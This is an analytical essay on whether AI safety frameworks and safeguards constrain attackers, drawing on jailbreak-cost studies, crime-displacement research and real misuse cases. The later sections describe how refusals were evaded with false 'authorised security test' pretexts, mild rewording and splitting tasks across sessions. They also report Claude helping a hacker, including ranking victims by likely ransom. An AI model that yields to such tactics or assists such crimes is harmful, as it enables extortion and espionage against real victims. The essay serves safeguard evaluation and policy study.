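# Do AI safety frameworks constrain only well-intentioned developers and leave determined attackers untouched?

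## What the objection says and how safety rules are supposed to work

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what protections it will apply when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most of these commitments are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

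Frameworks cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Fraud, harassment, most hacking and fake sexual images are far less severe than that. Developers handle them through usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with a model, and enforce those rules mainly through refusals and account bans. Much of the argument about safety frameworks is actually about usage policies.

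Both kinds of document take effect through safeguards, meaning any measures that stop or detect misuse. These include training a model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring, checking identities, and banning accounts.

Critics object that safety frameworks constrain only people who would have behaved well anyway. They argue that a determined attacker persuades the model to break its rules or switches to a model that has none, and that a reckless developer never writes a framework. Defenders reply that the rules make misuse slower and more expensive, expose some of it, and set norms that other developers come to follow.

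### From a written policy to a blocked request

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks in 2023, described their basic unit, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get that help from it.

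OpenAI tests its models for three groups of abilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Its evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, to find out what an attacker could extract after getting past the refusals. They compare the results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole production cycle without a person. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. An internal committee reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and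 the company's leadership decides.

The "then" consists of safeguards, and developers stack several because they expect each to leak. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a governance research institute, sorts current practice into five types. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the finished model to refuse. Once the model is in service they can monitor its use and control who gets access. The fifth type is testing before release, which informs the other four. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a 2024 plan that shows how the layers fit together while a model is running:

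- access controls decide which users get the standard protections and which vetted partners get looser ones;
- classifiers, small models that score text for danger, check requests and answers as they pass and can cut an answer off halfway;
- slower and more thorough classifiers go over the same traffic afterwards;
- a response team looks for jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get a model to break its rules, and patches them.

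Developers fear universal jailbreaks more than any other kind. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards for most harmful requests in a subject area.

All of these running layers need the developer to stand between the user and the model. This is possible with a hosted model, because people can use it only through the service of its developer or a partner, who can monitor use and cut it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer can't monitor those copies or ban the people using them. Training the model to refuse is of little help either, since Karnofsky points out that anyone who has the weights may be able to undo it.

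OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the late summer of 2026 shows the whole process in practice. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company said Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed it. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently, all in the browser component V8. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

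In the weeks before that announcement, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model still fails to refuse about one attempt in twelve, OpenAI backs it up with classifiers and later detection. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with a trusted access programme to follow. Programmes of this kind give vetted users, such as security professionals, a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

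OpenAI also told customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Those customers face these disruptions whether or not the checks hinder any attackers.

### Two claims in one objection

The objection that safety rules bind only the well-intentioned conflates a claim about developers with a claim about users. They need separate evidence, and one could be true while the other is false.

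The developer claim is that frameworks do not bind companies that refuse to adopt them, or that adopt and then ignore them. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write frameworks. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a piece published afterwards in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described such policies as unenforceable and said that companies could violate them without serious repercussions. The group still thought frameworks were useful as one layer of defence, but it also wanted binding law and thought the safety movement was spending too much of its political energy on voluntary commitments.

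Anthropic makes a version of the developer claim itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the company's earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI allows itself a narrower exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

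Karnofsky makes the main reply, which is that voluntary commitments are a prototype. Companies find out which tests and protections are practical, regulators can later adopt what works, and in the meantime firms may start to compete on safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an assessment of the first frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a middle position. It calls the frameworks beneficial on balance and demanding enough to count as a sign of seriousness, but too vague, and no substitute for public policy. It also raises the concern, contrary to Karnofsky's hope, that legislators may feel less need to act if companies look careful. A reader who commented under the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected to the word "repercussions", arguing that breaking a public promise can expose a company to claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading shareholders,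 and that teams and procedures are hard to dismantle once they exist.

The 2024 version of this dispute is partly out of date, because safety frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary for companies covered by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or the European Union's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that matches its practices to the California law and to the code of practice under the EU act.

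The user claim is that attackers defeat the safeguards or go elsewhere. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should spend their effort on hardening computer systems. Uren's case rests partly on free models catching up and partly on a report by the security firm OALABS Research about a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorised security test. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request more mildly and carried on.

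Uren concludes from this that security testing is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and work serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A request to probe a server looks identical whether it comes from the owner's contractor or from a thief, and only context tells them apart. This is a stronger argument against relying on refusals than against identity checks and long-run monitoring, which are meant to supply that context.

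Developers defend their safeguards against the user claim in modest terms. OpenAI relies on monitoring as well as refusals. If a model does help with something harmful, monitoring is meant to catch the user before the damage reaches an unacceptable scale. Anthropic expects its protections to keep catastrophic misuse by individuals and small teams from becoming more likely, but says it cannot offer a guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

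The two claims are connected because a developer who ignores frameworks may supply the model that a blocked attacker turns to next.

### What it means to constrain someone

A rule constrains an actor if it changes what the actor does. A constrained attacker might give up, or might still attack but do less harm, act later, pay more or run a greater risk of arrest. A constrained developer might release a model later, with stronger protections or to fewer people, or might not release it at all.

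By this standard, some familiar evidence proves less than either side thinks. A successful jailbreak shows that the safeguard did not stop the attacker, though it may have delayed them by a month. When a safeguard blocks a request, the person may still get the same answer elsewhere an hour later. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to hold Astra back is weaker evidence that its framework worked than it appears. The company had just had to deal with another of its unreleased models breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a company with no framework might also have slowed down after that.

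The same comparison underlies the idea of uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it. Evaluators have to choose which tools to assume the person has without the model. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots. That baseline is sensible for judging whether a model is dangerous. But the baseline for judging whether a safeguard on that model achieves anything has to be what attackers can get today, including every open-weight model they can download.

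Attackers also differ, most importantly in skill, resources and persistence, so an average over all of them is of little use. Anthropic's thresholds roughly track these differences. The lowest covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher one covers helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing make a new one (Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold in May 2026). At the highest level, where AI could replace whole teams of leading researchers, the company's recommendations for the industry include users supported by top-tier states.

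The three traits need not go together. The hacker in Addis Ababa had little skill, and left a CV showing a full name on the machine that launched the attacks. But the hacker was patient, and that was enough to get around refusals. An impatient expert may be easier to deter than a persistent amateur.

### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a would-be misuser can reach the same harmful end in two ways: defeat the safeguard on a hosted model, or use the best unguarded alternative. Each has a cost, in which time, effort and risk count as money. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper way. The barrier is therefore the smaller of the two costs:

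barrier = min(cost of defeating the safeguard, cost of the best unguarded alternative)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 would-be misusers, 900 will spend up to $50, 90 will spend up to $1,000, and 10 will spend any amount. Everyone whose limit is below the cost of getting past the barrier gives up.

| Cost of defeating the safeguard | Cost of the alternative | Barrier | Deterred | Not deterred |
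|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $300 | $300 | 900 | 100 |
| $2,000 | no alternative exists | $2,000 | 990 | 10 |
| $2,000 | free | $0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $20,000 | $300 | $300 | 900 | 100 |
| $20 | $300 | $20 | 0 | 1,000 |

Without a safeguard, all 1,000 people would go ahead, so the safeguard in the first row constrains 900 of them. The fourth row shows the limit of what a single developer can do. Making the safeguard ten times harder to defeat changes nothing there, because nobody was going to pay more than $300 anyway. Once a safeguard costs more to beat than the alternative costs to use, strengthening it further helps only if the alternative also becomes more expensive. In the last row, the safeguard is so weak that even casual misusers get past it.

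Counting how many people a safeguard deters can mislead, because the last ten may do most of the harm. Suppose each of the 900 would do 1 unit of damage, each of the 90 would do 10, and each of the 10 would do 1,000. The total is 11,800 units. Deterring the 900 prevents about 8% of it, and deterring the 90 as well brings that to about 15%. Someone concerned about the volume of petty fraud and someone concerned about a pandemic could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguard.

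The model leaves out several things that matter in real cases. It treats the two routes as equally good, but the unguarded model is often weaker, so an attacker who switches may do less damage. How much less depends on the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. An attacker blocked by a safeguard on the newest hosted model may have no real alternative for a while, then be able to switch with almost no extra effort once a comparable open-weight model appears. That change moves the case from the second row of the table to the third. Rivals can shorten the lag by distillation, training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

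Some attackers need much more effort than others to defeat the same safeguard. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend weeks on it, but once that person posts it online, the next thousand people can use it with almost no effort until the developer patches it. An estimate of how well a safeguard deters attackers should therefore include how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks and how likely monitoring is to lead to a ban or police action. Only people who use the hosted model face the risk from monitoring, so a cautious attacker has a reason to prefer the alternative even when the safeguard itself is easy to defeat.

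### What crime research found about displacement

Criminologists have long asked whether blocked attackers give up or move on. They call it displacement when a blocked activity shifts to another tool, target, time or method. Sceptics long raised displacement as an objection to situational crime prevention, which uses better locks, lighting, cameras or entry controls to change the setting of a crime rather than the offender's character. They argued that if burglars simply move on to other houses, the locks don't reduce burglary overall.

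Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers tested this in a 2009 review in the journal *Criminology*. They drew 574 observations from 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects, each a check for some form of displacement or its opposite. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found a diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell in places or forms that the project had not targeted. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the two effects, and in those studies less crime tended to move to other places than the project had prevented.

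Later work supports this. In 2011, Bowers, Shane Johnson and colleagues reviewed policing operations that concentrated on small areas, and found that crime fell in those areas with no significant rise around them. If anything, the neighbouring streets benefited slightly. In 2014, Johnson, Guerette and Bowers reviewed the evidence and concluded that displacement is far from inevitable and that diffusion of benefits is at least as likely.

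So in ordinary crime, not every blocked offender finds another way to offend. Many are opportunists, and a modest obstacle stops them. They correspond to the 900 in the cost model.

It is unclear how far this carries over to software, but an older study is probably a better guide than the averages. *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), a British Home Office study by Patricia Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and colleagues, compared two ways of introducing steering locks. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, in the 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971. In London, the share of new cars among those stolen dropped from about a fifth to about a twentieth within a few years, but thieves took older cars instead and total theft did not fall. The locks protected the cars that had them, but in Britain thieves could still find cars without them. Safeguards on some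 hosted AI models look more like the British policy than the West German one, because people can download capable open-weight models instead.

Evidence from online crime is mixed. Uren describes what followed Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that has been taking down criminal software services since 2024. Police took down the malware loader Bumblebee in May 2024, but it was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. When police shut other services, some criminals moved to Rhadamanthys, a program for stealing passwords and other data, which police took down in November 2025. Displacement was therefore quick, but the security firm Proofpoint, which Uren cites, found that customers had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods around new tools, and that sellers grew more suspicious about whom they dealt with. Each takedown disrupted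 the criminals, but police had to keep repeating them.

Software differs from burglary in ways that mostly favour the attacker. A burglar who moves to another district has to travel there and learn the area, while someone who moves to another model needs a download and suitable hardware, or a rented server. Once one person has worked out how to remove the refusals from an open-weight model, everyone else can use the result. The criminological averages also come from common offences such as burglary and car theft, so they include almost no data on the rare, patient, well-funded attackers that safety frameworks are mainly meant to stop.

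It is also harder to measure whether AI misuse has stopped or moved elsewhere. A criminologist can count burglaries in the next street, but a developer who bans an account usually can't tell whether its owner gave up, opened another account under a new name, or is now running a model at home.

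## How much effort safeguards cost an attacker: three sets of tests

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard, which is part of the model above, is easier to measure than displacement. Three organisations have published such measurements since December 2025, and their results seem to conflict at first. A British government institute found that experts needed about 40 times longer to break one model's protections than another's. An American nonprofit could break two models for less than $300 but couldn't break two others. The US Congress's auditors got a usable attack plan from all four services they tried, each within half a day.

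### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since late 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

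The comparison covers only two unnamed models and one subject. In the ten-minute test, the expert just had to find and exploit a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour test required a new method. Part of the difference in time therefore reflects whether a developer had fixed a publicly known weakness.

AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The safeguards slowed its experts down, but the answers they eventually got were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

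Whether seven hours is a lot depends on the attacker. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, ten minutes of expert time costs about $17 and seven hours costs $700. In the cost model's invented population, a cost of $17 would stop nobody, while $700 would stop the 900 casual misusers but not the 90 more committed ones. Beginners probably face a higher barrier, since AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. Attackers may also have to repeat the work, because developers patch jailbreaks. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic and helped the companies fix them.

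More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 AISI's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the earlier figure for biology, which may mean that OpenAI's protections against hacking have been catching up with those for biology. But "hacking tips" is a loose standard of success, and a single result can't establish a trend. AISI's latest published tests, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), don't settle the matter, because they measured what the models could do with the cyber safeguards switched off.

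### Why biology is better protected

AISI usually found the same model's protections much easier to break in other subjects than in biology. It gives two main reasons. First, several companies have built extra safeguards specifically against biological misuse, such as monitoring models that look only for that kind of request. Second, requests about biological weapons have comparatively few innocent uses, so a developer can block them broadly without turning away many paying customers. Blocking security testing as broadly would drive away legitimate customers, because defenders do it as well as attackers.

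The first reason probably matters more. Dangerous nuclear requests also have few innocent uses, yet the nonprofit FAR.AI got through two companies' protections in that subject with little effort. AISI also checked whether more capable models are inherently harder to break. It found almost no relationship in results from a public attack competition, where capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into building, testing and deploying them.

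Averages are misleading because basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others withstood many hours of specialist work. Even within one subject, a model sometimes answered a harmful request without any jailbreak.

### A price for each model

FAR.AI tried to measure the differences between companies in dollars. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the main models of four companies on requests involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components, and an experienced tester chose 500 more by hand. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a subject.

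The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The money spent on each model works out to about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither the random nor the hand-picked attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first one. They assumed the attacker would try each attack on a few requests, drop the attacks that failed, and test the promising ones thoroughly.

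| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | none found | none found |

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but the dollar amounts are rough. For example, cyber was Grok's weakest subject by simple division, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four subjects in which random search succeeded. Both methods also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and neither includes the cost of the attacker's time or the risk of getting caught.

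The last row of the table supports AISI's finding about biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak, even in the two weaker models. Hand-picked attacks found ten in the previous version of Grok but none in Grok 4.5, although the new version was no better in the other subjects and sometimes worse. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), doesn't fit these biology results, because it reports that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every subject tested.

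For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, "none found" shows that attacks of a known and fairly cheap kind rarely work, if at all. If three in every 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, a search of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The researchers calculated from this that an attacker who searched the same way would probably have to spend at least $14,200. That figure is a lower bound set by the size of the search, not a measured price for breaking Claude or GPT, and the same $14,200 appears for biology in Grok and Gemini.

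It also doesn't cover attacks outside the test. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which are more expensive but can work well against the best-defended models. Its automated grader missed about a quarter of the successful answers in a human-checked sample. Claude Fable 5 had also failed before the test. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model in June because of a cyber jailbreak and lifted the restriction at the end of the month, after a fix. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later.

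FAR.AI plans to update its results as companies release new models. The July figures are already out of date for OpenAI, which released Astra seven weeks after the test.

### One usable plan from each service

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether someone could get a plan for an attack from an ordinary chatbot, which is closer to what the public worries about. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid.

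All four services refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these measures each time with common techniques, and each service produced a plan in under 12 hours. The plans named methods and specific targets, and all but one included timing. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

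Readers can't use the report to rank the companies, because GAO tested each service only once and did not disclose which service produced which result. The 12-hour limit could also hide large differences, since a service whose safeguards failed after 20 minutes would get the same mark as one whose safeguards failed after 11 hours. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

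How much the services added is also uncertain. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the services turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the services mainly saved time. The comparison would be more convincing if GAO had given a second team the same task with only a search engine.

The four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. ABC News reported that Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity audits, acknowledged those assurances but said the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. The improvements may be real, but GAO ran only one round of tests, which can't show whether they would change the outcome.

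### Why the results differ

The GAO and FAR.AI results appear to conflict the most. GAO got attack plans from both Claude and ChatGPT in the spring, but FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's model in the summer.

A model can easily pass FAR.AI's test and fail GAO's. GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each service and could keep trying until they got it. FAR.AI needed a reusable method that worked on three quarters of the requests in a subject, and it didn't adjust its attacks in response to the model's answers. GAO's standard is more relevant to someone who wants to commit a single attack. A universal jailbreak matters more to someone who needs help with many steps of a long project, such as making a biological weapon, or who wants to pass the method on to others.

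The tests also covered different subjects. Neither of GAO's scenarios involved biology, where protection is strongest. A plan to attack a substation also draws on maps, public event calendars and product information, most of which a model would give to anyone. The outside experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests disagreed most about which were clearly harmful in chemistry and explosives, because legitimate industrial work in those subjects overlaps with harmful work.

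The models' age probably explains less of the difference. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, after GAO's tests, so the investigators must have used an older Claude. But FAR.AI also tested the preceding models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in them either.

AISI's results are easier to reconcile with the others. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, as FAR.AI does, but they invent new methods when the known ones fail. A specialist with a day to spend can therefore break a model that resists known attacks. The ChatGPT model that AISI broke in May to get hacking advice may even have been GPT-5.5, in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak a few weeks later.

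### Can attackers shop for the weakest service?

The evidence can be read in two ways. On the optimistic reading, safeguards make attacks take substantially more effort where developers invest in them. AISI's comparison and the gap between the models FAR.AI tested both support this. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The improvement also seems to have impressed a sceptic. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, introduced FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, as someone who until recently had doubted that effective defences were possible.

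On the pessimistic reading, these safeguards matter little because an attacker can switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so the security of the whole system depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. The cost model puts the same limit on what one developer can achieve, even if the alternative has safeguards, as long as it is cheaper to break. In chemistry, an attacker could use FAR.AI's methods on Grok for about $102, however well Anthropic protects Claude. If SpaceXAI brought Grok up to Gemini's level, the price would roughly triple, to $307. Raising it further would require Google to improve Gemini as well.

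Across these four services, the pessimistic reading holds for chemistry, explosives, nuclear material and hacking. It is much weaker for biology, because FAR.AI's random search found no low-effort way past any of the four services' biology safeguards. Biology is also one of the subjects that safety frameworks were written for. An attacker can still use open-weight models instead, which makes the biology result less reassuring.

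None of the testers switched services in search of a weaker one. GAO assigned each scenario to a service and the investigators stayed with it, while FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model. The idea that attackers would switch is therefore an assumption, and the crime research suggests that some would give up instead. In FAR.AI's version of the argument, the attacker may find a weak model first, or may settle for something less severe or be noticed before then. Trying several services makes detection more likely if the attacker begins with well-monitored ones, but an attacker who knows which service is weakest can start there and avoid most of the risk.

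GAO's result doesn't fit either reading well. Its investigators didn't have to look for a laxer service, because they eventually got what they wanted from every one. Despite the stronger companies' investment, half a day of persistence was still enough to get an ordinary chatbot to help plan a single conventional attack.

AISI makes a more modest case for strong safeguards on the leading models. It expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so that eventually not every such model will be well guarded. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay cheap, widespread access to a dangerous ability and give defenders time to prepare. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Attackers shorten it when they look for a less guarded model with the ability they want.

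### Testers are not typical attackers

Most people who misuse AI are less skilled than the testers, and skill made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those that the experienced tester chose. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Some testers also have help that outsiders lack. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, the company supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. GAO's investigators relied on common techniques, so their results may be a better guide to what a persistent member of the public could do.

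Testers also have no reason to fear being caught. When a service suspended a GAO account, the investigator could treat the suspension as a finding, but a person planning a real bombing would have to wonder whether the company had called the police. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in total, and its price estimates cover computing but not the risk of sending even a small fraction of those prompts under one's own name. The tests therefore measure refusals and filters much better than they measure monitoring and bans, which work partly by scaring people off. A nervous amateur probably faces a much greater deterrent than $58 or a few hours' work.

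The tests may err in the other direction for a well-resourced group. AISI's experts spent hours on a model, and FAR.AI's search cost thousands of dollars. A state-backed team could spend months and far more money, use false identities, and keep any jailbreak it found secret so that the developer wouldn't patch it.

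## Crime, espionage and violence with the help of Claude and ChatGPT

Evidence of how real offenders use models with safeguards comes from files that careless attackers left behind and from AI companies' own accounts of users they banned. Some of the most detailed files came from the hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies.

### A hacker using someone else's account

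The hacker used Claude Code and Codex, programs in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models write software and run commands on a computer largely on their own. Both programs saved logs of their sessions on the server where they ran, which the hacker had taken over from a stranger. The server's owner noticed the intrusion, copied the hacker's files and gave them to a security firm, whose findings OALABS Research published in June 2026 as *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

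The two models blocked the hacker only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most of these blocks came late, when the hacker already had the data and asked how to make money from it. A company that orders a security test has no use for that information, so the models had a clearer sign at this stage that the work was criminal. But after some rewording, the hacker got past the blocks and received a list of options that included extortion and selling the data. In one session, Claude ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay.

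The logs contain no confirmation that the hacker made any money. If the hacker made none, the safeguards may have had little to do with it, since someone who needed a model to do most of the hacking may also not have known how to extort a company.

The hacker used a Claude installation that belonged to a software developer, who built websites with it. An intruder had broken into the developer's server on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later the hacker copied the entire server, including Claude, and from then on both the developer and the hacker were using the same installation. The hacker's folders held several more stolen copies of Claude. If Anthropic had banned the account, the developer would have lost access and the hacker could have tried the next copy. An identity check might have made things worse, because it would have confirmed that the account belonged to a real developer doing ordinary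 work.

### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

The hacker claimed to be running an authorised security test. Thousands of security professionals truthfully tell the models the same thing every day. Years earlier, OALABS Research had studied a leaked manual from the ransomware gang Conti and concluded that often the only difference between such a test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report.

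Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 people ask a model to probe a server for weaknesses, and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that stops 90% of the criminals and wrongly stops 5% of everyone else would block 90 criminals and 495 legitimate users. The developer could make the filter more lenient to block fewer legitimate users, but more criminals would also get through because the two groups use the same words.

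OALABS Research ran into such false alarms itself when Claude repeatedly blocked its work on a tool for reading the hacker's logs. In an editor's note in its report, OALABS argues against stricter refusals for this reason, and adds that attackers could probably repeat these break-ins with less restrictive models.

Long-run monitoring would have drawn on more evidence than refusals did, because the hacker's full sessions showed break-ins at one company after another, followed by questions about ransom.

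Attackers respond by splitting up the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, someone in Iran used free accounts, spread over 16 nominally separate organisations, to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the same person broke the job into small pieces and spread them over later, shorter sessions. To catch this, a developer has to link sessions and accounts, and the attacker can keep working in the meantime.

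### A spying campaign and 832 banned accounts

Anthropic had already dealt with a much more capable group that used the same two tricks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks so Claude never saw the whole plan.

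The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and authorities.

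Refusals therefore failed to stop this group, and monitoring worked only after some of the break-ins. It is hard to say how much the safeguards helped protect the targets that escaped. Many probably had decent defences of their own, and Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by inventing passwords or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to the next inside a victim's network. Most attackers used Claude to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it for the hands-on work afterwards.

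Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only banned accounts they had enough detail about, so the percentages may not hold for banned hackers in general, let alone for those Anthropic missed.

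Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap is small, presumably because the model makes up for much of what beginners can't do. Losing access to Claude slows an expert down but may leave a beginner with little ability to attack anyone, so a ban should hurt beginners more, as long as they can't easily get another account or model.

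The study doesn't cover what people did after their bans, so it doesn't show how many of the 832 gave up. Anthropic used the results to change its safeguards. Its most capable models now block some requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Security professionals can apply to a trusted access programme for dual-use work.

### Stolen keys and resold access

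By the time Anthropic cut them off, several of the groups in Anthropic's September report had already taken a great deal of data.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
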